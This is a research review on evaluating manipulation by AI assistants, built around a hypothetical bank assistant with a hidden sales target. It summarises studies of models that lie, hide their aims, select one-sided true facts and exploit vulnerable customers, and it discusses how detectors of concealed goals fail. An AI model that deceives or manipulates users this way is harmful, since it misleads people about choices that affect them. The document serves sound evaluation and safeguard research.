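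An evaluator therefore can't treat the size of the fall as the part of a belief that depended on deception. The starting level is also the wrong standard for judging whether savers have fully recovered from the lie. Suppose 20% of savers who never talked to the assistant would choose the risky fund, but only 12% would after reading an accurate correction of common mistakes about it. If misled savers read the same correction and 20% still choose the fund, the lie still seems to be affecting them, because the figure would be 12% if they had never talked to the assistant. To detect this, the evaluator has to give the correction to some savers who never talked to the assistant.

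In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment, but remained about as good at lowering it. The model didn't argue for the theory in around 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it once it began to set out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect it had when it could lie.

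So the ability to lie mattered, but the model could still mislead people by selecting true claims that supported the wrong conclusion. Correcting only the falsehoods would leave much of this influence in place, so the evaluator supplies the missing arguments in a separate step.

The fourth experiment used newer models with their usual safeguards. When told to increase belief in a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised it by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite and lowered it by 14. This time the researchers gave the corrective conversation both to people who had heard arguments for the theory and to people who had heard arguments against it. It reversed the effect of the misleading conversations and preserved the effect of the others. That is encouraging, but the test was easy for the second group, because a model correcting false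 claims about a conspiracy theory will usually support what that group had already heard.

### Telling people beforehand

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosed a chatbot's aim to some participants before the conversation. In July 2026, they had 1,500 UK adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to win them over with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw the label plus a card that explained the chatbot's goal and quoted its instructions, including the one to keep its goal secret.

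Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the full card. After statistical adjustment, revealing the persuasive purpose reduced the effect by 6.83 points compared with the label alone. The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

People who saw the full card also argued more in their heads against the chatbot, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and found it more manipulative. They didn't leave early, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. The card combined the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

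A much vaguer warning may work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) describe two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They told some participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning cut political persuasion by roughly half. Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

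But *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found no clear effect of disclosure when an AI system used evidence to argue against conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9.1 points among people who knew the AI would try to persuade them and by 10.9 among those who didn't. The experiment could reliably detect only large differences. Disclosure is unlikely to have halved the drop in belief, but a reduction of a third is quite possible.

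These results fit the idea that good evidence still persuades people who know the AI's aim, since a conspiracy theory can conflict with the facts in a way that a policy preference usually can't. But the disclosure was also much weaker than the British card, which quoted an order to conceal the goal. It was one added sentence, and the same instructions still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental".

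In the same experiment, a version of the AI system that had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning reduced belief by only 3.8 points. Disclosing the aim of both versions would have tested the idea more directly. If the idea is right, disclosure should remove a larger share of the effect for the version without evidence.

Disclosing the aim beforehand also tests something different from disclosing it afterwards, because people who know the aim pay attention to different things and may respond differently. A bank can use disclosure beforehand to learn what would happen if it announced its commission. To find out whether a choice that savers have already made depended on concealment, the evaluator has to leave the conversation unchanged and reveal the aim at the end.

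After revealing an assistant's aim, the evaluator has to ask for the saver's choice again, because a saver may well think less of the assistant and follow its advice anyway. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, revealed a chatbot's harmful hidden incentive at the end of an experiment. People then rated its advice less favourably, but the researchers didn't ask again about the belief the chatbot had tried to change. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to people's physiological signals. After a disclosure halfway through the session, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes moved about as much as before. The disclosure always came at the same point, so something else about the second half could explain the lower ratings.

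### Rejecting sound information

The disclosure test can make a fair assistant look manipulative, because people who feel tricked may reject good information along with bad. Memory researchers have found something similar when people witness an event and then get someone else's account of it. According to *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, warning people about the account can lead them to reject accurate details in it. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect.

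Something similar may have happened in the British experiment, since the chatbot was supposed to rely on evidence. But that evidence may not have been sound. The chatbot's instructions came from the earlier political persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which a focus on facts made GPT-4o less accurate. Some people who discounted what the chatbot told them may have been right.

The general warning raises the same concern, because people could apply it to any chatbot, including an honest one. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that its effect varied across topics or between factual and emotional appeals, as we would expect if people discounted everything. However, many of the individual estimates were imprecise. The researchers say future work should look for ways to limit manipulative AI without losing the benefits of accurate AI.

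Savers may also leave the risky fund out of distrust rather than resentment. They can't easily check most of what an assistant tells them, so learning about a commission gives them reason to doubt even its true claims. In the British experiment, people who saw the full card did not become significantly angrier, which suggests distrust more than resentment. An evaluator can roughly tell the two apart by having an independent adviser confirm which of the assistant's claims were true and then asking savers to choose again. Those who only distrusted the source should return to the risky fund, while those who are angry with the bank may stay away.

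### Preferences that survive disclosure

The test can also miss manipulation, as approval afterwards can. If the assistant shamed a saver into caring less about losses, the saver will judge the disclosure by their new preferences.

False beliefs can persist too. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes the continued-influence effect, in which a claim keeps affecting people's memory, reasoning and decisions after an explicit retraction. *Does truth matter to voters?* cites an experiment in which Ecker and colleagues had people read a fictitious report about a robbery. The report first said police suspected Aboriginal Australians and later withdrew this. When asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding them, some participants still suggested the robbers had been speaking an Aboriginal language. Most participants could recall the correction when asked directly.

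Similarly, a saver might correctly answer that the risky fund had six losing years and still think of it as the fund that rarely loses money. So the evaluator should ask savers not only to repeat the corrected fact but also to use it, for example by estimating how much they would have after ten years.

Moods may be just as hard to undo. In two studies reported in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024), people played an online ball game in which the other players appeared to exclude them. This worsened their mood, and explaining the deception didn't undo the effect. If an assistant made a saver anxious about falling behind their friends, the anxiety might also persist after the saver learned the assistant's aim.

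For these reasons, if users stick with a choice after learning the assistant's aim, that is only weak evidence that the influence was fair. Most people who had kept a sponsored book kept it again after Salvi and colleagues told them about the persuasion, and learning about the bias didn't reduce the shift in views among people who wrote with biased autocomplete. Some of these people may have had good reasons for their choices or views, but others may have been unable to undo the influence.

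### Subtracting the reaction to the disclosure itself

To find out how much of a fall is a reaction to the disclosure itself, the evaluator has to try the same disclosure on people whose assistant argued fairly. Some savers in each group should also choose again without hearing anything new, because people sometimes change their answers when asked twice. In this invented example, both assistants persuade equally many people:

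| | Chose the risky fund after the chat | Chose it when asked again | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading assistant, aim revealed | 45% | 30% | −15 points |
| Misleading assistant, nothing revealed | 45% | 43% | −2 points |
| Fair assistant, aim revealed | 45% | 36% | −9 points |
| Fair assistant, nothing revealed | 45% | 44% | −1 point |

The assistant's unfair methods can explain only 5 points of the 15-point drop in the top row. Asking again accounts for 2 points, so the disclosure lowered the share of savers choosing the risky fund by 13 points. But the disclosure also lowered that share by 8 points among savers who had heard fair arguments. An evaluator who looked only at the top row might attribute all 15 points to the unfair methods.

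With 200 savers in each group, those 5 points would be very uncertain. If 2% of savers in every group switch towards the risky fund when asked again, the true figure could range from about −4 to 14. The evaluator would need more than 600 savers per group to be reasonably sure that the true figure isn't zero. If one assistant persuaded far more people than the other, the evaluator should also compare the share of each shift that disappeared, since a larger shift can shrink by more points.

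The subtraction corrects for savers who reject sound information, but not for changed preferences that persist after the assistant reveals its aim. Suppose another assistant shamed savers into choosing the risky fund, and revealing its aim lowered the share who chose that fund by only 2 points. Subtracting the fair assistant's 8 points would make shaming look more legitimate than fair advice. The evaluator can catch this mistake by checking whether savers gave less weight to safety during the chat and still did after the disclosure.

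Giving both groups the same disclosure honestly also takes some care. If the fair assistant had no sales target, telling savers that it did would deceive them and could turn them against good advice. One solution is to give both assistants the target, but require the fair one to make only accurate claims and to mention the risky fund's drawbacks. The disclosure is then true for both groups, but the subtraction shows only what the unfair arguments added, because the target was secret in both.

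Alternatively, the evaluator can tell every saver, "In this study, we told some assistants to promote the risky fund, and yours may have been one of them." This is true whichever assistant a saver talked to, so it allows a comparison with a neutral assistant that has no target. The disclosure is weaker, though, because savers may assume it doesn't apply to them.

### Deceiving participants and putting it right

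To test the effect of a hidden aim, an evaluator has to hide it from participants, and testing a lying assistant exposes them to lies. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes the American psychologists' ethics code, which tells researchers to explain any deception as early as feasible and to let participants withdraw their data. This debriefing is meant to correct false beliefs, relieve distress, hold researchers accountable and restore some of the participants' autonomy. But the same work argues that debriefing can't make up for the dishonesty, because nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened.

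This objection seems right, but researchers can get partial consent in advance. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers warned participants on the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate. An evaluator could likewise tell savers that some assistants in the study may give poor advice. The warning would make everyone more suspicious and probably reduce the assistant's influence, but that is acceptable when the subject is people's pensions. The bank should also make sure nobody can move real money until the debriefing is over.

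A brief note at the end of a survey may not be enough to correct false beliefs. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) showed some people misinformation about COVID-19, which raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with people who saw none. Among those who were then given a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance, so the debriefing may have had no effect.

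In two further experiments, the researchers then gave people a detailed fact-check straight after the main questions and had them tick a box to affirm that they had seen false information. This improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect. Some of the improvement may be superficial, since it is awkward to endorse a claim moments after affirming that it is false. Clayton and colleagues call for research on whether the changes are sincere and lasting.

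Some evidence suggests that the effects of a good debriefing last. *Debriefing works* reports that people believed fake news stories less a week after a detailed debriefing, although some still had memories of the events in them. In *Unringing the bell*, very few people still held a false memory or belief three days after a debriefing, but only 101 of the 123 participants answered the follow-up survey. The most aggrieved participants may have been the least likely to reply.

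A correction can also go too far. Lowering belief in a false conspiracy theory below its starting level does no harm, but a saver who leaves thinking that the risky fund had nine losing years is still wrong. The evaluator should judge the debriefing by whether savers' beliefs match the fund's record, and correct again any beliefs that don't. If an AI system does the correcting, somebody has to check its claims too.

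Some people will find the disclosure unpleasant. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk to an AI companion for a month and then revealed its goal for each conversation. Some felt empowered, while others became disenchanted with the companion. Savers who have come to rely on an assistant may need time to ask questions and a human adviser to talk to.

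Letting people withdraw their data can also distort the result, as missing answers do in the delayed test, because the angriest savers are probably the most likely both to withdraw and to abandon the risky fund. The evaluator has to respect decisions to withdraw, but should report how many people withdrew from each group.

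## Checking the conversation for false claims and manipulative tactics

An evaluator can correct only the false claims they know about, so before the debriefing somebody has to check what the assistant told each saver. An AI judge, a language model instructed to check or label text, can do most of this checking if people verify a sample of its output.

### How to audit a transcript

The evaluator first splits each reply into separate claims, because one sentence can mix true claims with false ones. Suppose the assistant tells a saver that the risky fund lost money in only three of the past ten years, so it will almost certainly leave them better off by age 65. It adds that most people their age choose the fund and that a discount on fees ends on Friday.

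| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The fund lost money in three of the past ten years | Compare it with the fund's record, which shows six |
| The saver will almost certainly be better off by 65 | Nobody can confirm a forecast, so ask whether the fund's past returns justify "almost certainly" |
| Most people of the saver's age choose the fund | Compare it with the bank's sales figures |
| The discount ends on Friday | Read the terms of the offer |

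The truth check should come before the search for tactics, because the assistant would use the same words for a real deadline, which is useful information, as for an invented one, which is false urgency.

The evaluator then looks for what the assistant left out, using a list of the facts a saver needs to compare the funds, such as their track records, their fees and the bank's commission. Someone should write the list before reading any transcripts, because a missing fact is hard to notice while following a fluent argument.

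Next, the judges label tactics from a written list. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) defines 17 tactics, including guilt, flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, and gives an example of each. It helps to add near misses, which resemble a tactic but shouldn't be labeled as one. For example, telling savers that their family would be disappointed in them is a guilt trip, but asking whether they have discussed the decision with their family isn't. As with the written answers in the awareness test, the judges shouldn't know which assistant each saver talked to.

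AI judges can check factual claims on a large scale. In their study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues used language models to count and check 466,769 claims. On a sample, the AI's counts correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.87, and its accuracy ratings at 0.84. These correlations are high, but they would be just as high if the judge rated every claim 20 points too generously, so the evaluator should also compare the judge's average rating with the fact-checkers'. For the saver's assistant, the judge would need the funds' documents, because a web search may not turn up the right figures.

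### What agreement between judges shows

People agree less about tactics than about facts, and simple percentages hide this. Suppose two judges read 1,000 replies and each flags 100 as manipulative, but they have only 55 of these in common. They still agree on 91% of replies, because neither flagged the other 855. Two judges who each flagged 10% of replies at random would agree on 82%. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

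kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

How well judges agree depends a lot on what they are asked. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models advise invented customers, many of whom mentioned a problem such as being anxious or short of money. In most conversations, the company had told the model to promote one of two options. The table compares agreement in that study with agreement about tactics in two others, including Smith and colleagues' pilot work for an interface that warns users about manipulation. The figure for Shen and colleagues uses a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

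| Question for the judges | Two people | AI judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply push the company's option? (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Does it use the customer's situation as leverage? (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Which tactic does the message use? (Shen and colleagues) | 0.47 | Not reported |
| Which tactics and hidden incentives does the reply contain? (Smith and colleagues) | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.01 to 0.11 |

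The researchers calculated the 0.89 in the second row only for replies on which both people had agreed, which left out the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that the AI judges did better than people. Some tactics are also much easier to label than others. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), a study of messages in a strategy game, an AI judge agreed well with experts about apologies and compliments. Across all tactics it agreed with them only moderately, though still better than crowd workers did.

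High agreement shows that the instructions are clear enough for different judges to apply them in the same way, but the labels can still be wrong. Two language models trained on similar text may miss the same subtle pressure, and two people who practised on the same examples may make the same mistake. Even a correct label doesn't establish that the tactic worked or was unfair. For example, a sentence can appeal to fear when the saver has good reason to be afraid.

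Low agreement on the labels is a reason to doubt any result based on them. Akbulut and colleagues compared their judge of manipulative cues with university experts, using examples that were meant to be clear. The judge's accuracy was 57%, and the experts confirmed 70% of the cues it flagged. The cue rates in the Google DeepMind studies are therefore rough, but comparing two versions of an assistant can still be informative if the judge makes the same mistakes with both.

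### Do tactics predict how far people move?

If the listed tactics changed people's minds, conversations that contain them should tend to produce larger shifts. Shen and colleagues tested this with PUPPET, a collection of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high. Two groups talked to an ordinary assistant. In the other four, the assistant had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. After 5 to 10 exchanges, everyone rated the statement again.

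Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting moves in either direction. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the belief it served. But detecting tactics barely helped identify whose beliefs had moved. The researchers had GPT-4o score every conversation with prompts from four earlier methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had correlations with the size of the shift between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

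The researchers also asked four models to predict each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding information about people's backgrounds and personalities made little difference for most of the models.

Shen and colleagues conclude that spotting manipulative language and predicting belief change are different tasks. This seems right, but their comparison favours the predictions. The models were given each person's first rating, which helps predict the shift because someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle. The detectors were also judged only on the size of a shift, while the predictions were judged on its size and direction. The best model's typical error was still 20 points, compared with about 22 from guessing the average shift for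 everybody, and neither method could replace asking savers what they believe.

Part of the difficulty is that people's ratings on a 100-point scale vary for reasons that don't appear in any transcript. The same tactic can also affect two people in opposite ways. Guilt might lead one saver to switch funds and make another annoyed enough to stay with their current fund.

### Showing users the tactics

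Labels might still help people during a conversation. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues reported a test of DISARM, their interface for flagging manipulative replies as they appear. They had 488 Americans ask an assistant for advice while it secretly steered them towards a harmful belief, and gave about half of them the interface. After the assistant's third reply, these users saw a warning that it could be manipulative. Manipulative replies then carried a tag, and users could click to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

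Before the debriefing, people who saw no flags had moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while people who saw the flags had moved 3.3 points, 78% less. Those who saw the flags also trusted the assistant's intentions less (3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0) and found its advice more biased (5.6 instead of 4.3). Their willingness to act on the advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of the assistant's ethics.

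The researchers assigned the interface at random, so the 12-point difference is good evidence that the interface reduced the immediate shift. The 78% figure is less certain because participants discussed statements they had given low ratings, and low ratings tend to rise on their own. The assistant may not have caused all of the shift in either group.

The experiment also can't show that the tactic labels caused the effect, because the interface also included a general warning and revealed the assistant's aim. In other experiments, general warnings alone have halved political persuasion. No one used the interface with an honest assistant, so the flags may have made people reject advice of any kind.

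The flags were also more accurate than a bank or regulator could expect, because the assistant had to choose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues took this approach because their AI classifier had hardly agreed with people. Their result shows what reliable flags might achieve, but nobody has built a detector that can produce them from the conversation alone.

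### A hidden aim without a list of tactics

An assistant may not need to be given psychological tactics to steer people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario came with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o. One was neutral, one had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option, including from one harmful option to another.

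| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden aim, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made no detectable difference, but with only about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 10 points.

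In addition to having an aim, the version without the list earned points for each harmful choice, had information about the user's personality traits, and was instructed to think about the user's emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. It could have come up with guilt trips and flattery by itself, but Sabour and colleagues report the mix of tactics only for the version with the list. So the study shows that the AI steered people without developers supplying the tactics, but it doesn't show that the AI did so without using any.

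Removing manipulative tactics from a bank assistant's instructions therefore isn't much of a safeguard if the sales target stays. The list of tactics may have made the steering easier to spot. Among people who discussed purchases, 29% of those who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those who talked to the version without it.

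### Persuading with facts

Focusing on facts and evidence, which few lists of manipulative tactics would include, was the most effective strategy in the three political experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with AI models about a total of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Recasting the issue in moral terms worked less well than the simple instruction, and adapting the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

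Across the versions they tested, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness. More persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. In the conditions that the researchers' analysis identified as most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them, or about seven, were inaccurate. In the average condition, it made 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16.0% of them, or about one, were inaccurate.

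The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, since conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. If so, an auditor could find many false claims from a persuasive assistant even though removing them would hardly reduce its influence. The false claims would still matter, because a saver who believes one may act on it.

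The June 2026 experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested the role of quantity more directly. The AI's opponents included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The debaters then had hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still moved people 4.1 points more than they did. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its estimated advantage was 0.0 points, and the true difference probably lies between −1.7 and 1.6.

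This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage came from delivering more text faster. The evidence that it came from the number of claims in particular is less direct. The limit cut claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, but shorter messages also leave less room for explanation, and slow replies may be less engaging. Still, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion across the different kinds of human and AI persuader, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did.

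Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. Savers are therefore unlikely to report false claims themselves.

### Steering with true facts

True but one-sided claims can steer people too, as the conspiracy experiments showed, and an assistant that relies on them can pass both the fact-check and the search for tactics. A single transcript can't show that the selection was deliberate, since every conversation leaves something out. The pattern becomes visible across many conversations, as in this invented example:

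| Fact | Favours | Mentioned by a neutral assistant | Mentioned by the assistant under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risky fund has higher average returns | Risky fund | 90% | 96% |
| The saver has time to recover from losses | Risky fund | 60% | 88% |
| The risky fund had six losing years in ten | Steady fund | 85% | 40% |
| The risky fund charges higher fees | Steady fund | 70% | 12% |

Because savers were randomly assigned to the two assistants, differences in their interests can't explain gaps this large. The counts still miss differences in emphasis, since an assistant could mention the fees once, in the middle of a long paragraph, and the high returns in every reply.

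What an AI includes or leaves out can influence a user's choice even when nobody has given the system a sales target. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries had framed the reviews more positively.

Jiang and colleagues show how hard it is to trace this kind of steering to a company's instructions. They trained a detector on replies from models with an open sales goal, then tested it on models told to hide the goal and give only plain facts. The detector would pick a push that came from such orders over one that a model had made by itself 48% of the time, no better than guessing. A detector trained on plain-facts replies was almost always right. One trained on models posing as neutral advisers did nearly as well, at 93%,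 but one trained on models posing as caring friends managed only 59%. So the text contains clues, and an auditor doesn't need examples of the exact style of concealment, but a detector's accuracy depends on which styles it has seen.

A simpler test is to ask the assistant the same question with and without the sales target, though a regulator who has only the transcripts can't run it. Jiang and colleagues recorded which of two options each model recommended without a goal, then told it to promote the other. In one case, a customer short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it. Across the nine open models in the study, the share of replies pushing the company's option rose from 14% to 54%.

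### What transcript checks are good for

Transcript checks are best at finding falsehoods. The evaluator can compare a claim about the fund's losses with the record, show the saver the difference and tell the bank which claim to correct, without having to define manipulation.

They can also screen far more conversations than anyone could follow up with interviews, as long as people read what they flag. In the customer-service study, AI judges without special training averaged no more than 62% accuracy at telling whether a push exploited the customer's situation, compared with 50% for guessing. Trained detectors reached 79% when given only the reply and 83% when they were also given the customer's message.

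Even a good detector produces many false alarms when manipulation is rare. In a test where 9.1% of replies were exploitative, one of the best detectors found 67% of them, and 65% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of replies were exploitative, the same detector would flag about 4,200 of every 100,000 replies, and only about 670 of those flags would be correct. The bank should therefore use flags to decide which conversations people read first, not to count manipulated savers. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. The detectors missed more exploitative replies to customers who had disclosed a vulnerability than to other customers, perhaps because comforting people and exploiting them use many of the same words.

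The audit can't show how a conversation affected the saver. One person may read that the fund had three losing years, remember that the factsheet says six, and ignore the assistant. Another may hear only true, relevant facts and end up caring half as much about losses. The evaluator needs the measurements of beliefs and weights to tell these savers apart, and the transcripts can then help explain the result. If savers now believe the fund had three losing years, the transcripts should show whether the assistant told them so. If their weight on safety fell although the audit found nothing wrong, the evaluator should check which facts the assistant left out before concluding that the assistant was fair.

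## Measuring preference change in everyday use

Transcripts and measurements together can explain what happened in one conversation, but people don't normally use an assistant the way participants in an experiment do. In the political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had agreed to discuss an issue with an AI model for a fee. They could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so many were probably interested. A company or campaign can rarely get people to discuss its chosen topic at all.

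A short paid conversation can overstate an assistant's influence because it guarantees the user's attention, but it can also understate that influence because some of it may build up slowly. Suppose an assistant lowers the weight savers put on safety by 0.01 standard deviations a week. An evaluator would not notice this in a one-session test, but after a year the total would be about half a standard deviation if the weekly changes kept adding up. To find out which problem is bigger, researchers have to follow people through weeks or months of ordinary use.

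### Eight weeks of covert arguments

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

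The open conversation shows that people like these could change their minds about the policy and that the survey could detect it. This makes the small covert effect harder to attribute to fixed views or crude questions.

However, the two kinds of persuasion differed in more than secrecy. The open conversation was probably fresher in people's minds when they answered. But if its effect faded like GPT-4o's in the earlier political experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, still four times the covert effect. The open conversation was also meant to persuade from the start, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for an opportunity. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hiding an aim makes arguments weaker. Testing a chatbot that argued openly whenever the policy came up would help separate the effect of secrecy from that of having fewer opportunities.

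The 0.034 is an average over everyone with the covert chatbot, including any users who never mentioned the policy and whose views the chatbot had no chance to change. If everyone discussed the policy, eight weeks of covert arguments had a tiny effect on each person. If only one in ten did, the same average would mean an effect of 0.34 on those people, almost as large as that of the open conversation.

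Many users may have had little reason to mention politics. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up about 77% of use. Some of the information requests may have been political, but most people who ask for help with an email probably don't go on to debate economic policy.

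The experiment also did not test personal choices, purchases or companionship. In Gorodnichenko and Heil's experiment, five minutes of advice changed household spending, and in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a persuasive chatbot got most shoppers to pick a sponsored book. Both of these experiments gave people a reason to discuss the decision being studied, as a bank's assistant would, but neither followed them through weeks of ordinary use.

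### How many people a small effect requires

Researchers often plan for 80% power with a 5% two-sided test. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. The 5% is the chance of wrongly finding an effect, in either direction, when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect² = 15.7 / effect²

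The effect is in standard deviations. 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

Asking people for their views beforehand can greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs, because much of the variation in their final answers comes from differences they started with. If a pre-test explains three quarters of this variation, only a quarter remains as noise, so researchers need only a quarter as many people to measure an effect with the same precision.

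| Effect in standard deviations | People per group without a pre-test | People per group with the pre-test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (one open conversation) | 120 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 390 |
| 0.034 (eight weeks of covert arguments) | 13,600 | 3,400 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 39,000 |

The last column is optimistic for a study that lasts two months. A pre-test explains three quarters of the variation only if its correlation with the final answers is about 0.87. With a correlation of 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.034 would take about 6,900 people per group. Researchers also have to allow for dropout. If 30% of participants drop out, a study needs to recruit about 4,900 people per group to finish with 3,400.

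If Kalla's three groups were the same size, each had about 1,050 people. Even with the better pre-test, a comparison between groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.06 or more, and has roughly a one in three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034.

If an effect accumulates, running a study for longer can be better than recruiting more people. Detecting the effect of the hypothetical assistant that shifts savers by 0.01 a week would require 157,000 people per group after one week but only about 60 after a year. This assumes that the weekly changes don't fade and that few people leave the study, which are hard conditions to meet over a year.

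### What a null result means

In a null result, researchers can't distinguish the effect from zero, though it may not be zero. Such a result can still be good evidence that the effect is small. For example, with 1,050 people per group and the better pre-test, an estimate of 0.034 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.08. That range includes zero, so the chatbot might have had no effect, but the upper end is less than a quarter of the effect of one open conversation.

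Whether an effect is small enough to ignore depends on how many people use the system and what they stand to lose. A bank assistant that moves 1% of 500,000 savers into an unsuitable fund affects 5,000 people. To detect a rise from 30% to 31% in the share who choose the risky fund, an evaluator would need about 33,000 savers in each group. A large bank could run a study of that size with its own customers, but most universities couldn't. The evaluator should decide before the study what the smallest worrying effect is, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes it.

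A finding of no average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. To look for such an effect, the evaluator can compare only the savers who brought up the funds, with either the steering assistant or the neutral one. The comparison is fair if savers are included based on their first question about the funds, before the assistant has had a chance to steer them.

This can also reduce the number of people needed. If one in ten savers asks about the funds and the effect on those who ask is 0.34, the evaluator needs 1,360 savers per group, of whom 136 will ask. Averaging over everyone would require 13,600 per group.

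### Companionship and other slow changes

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on slow changes. The researchers worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people, who had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. By the end, people had become more inclined to discuss personal issues with an AI and less inclined to discuss them with a human, but only when conversations turned personal.

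Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show how these preferences would have changed without it. Participants also had to chat with it daily, which guaranteed some attention, as a paid experiment does. Still, unlike the political experiment, the study tests whether using an AI system changes how much people want to use it.

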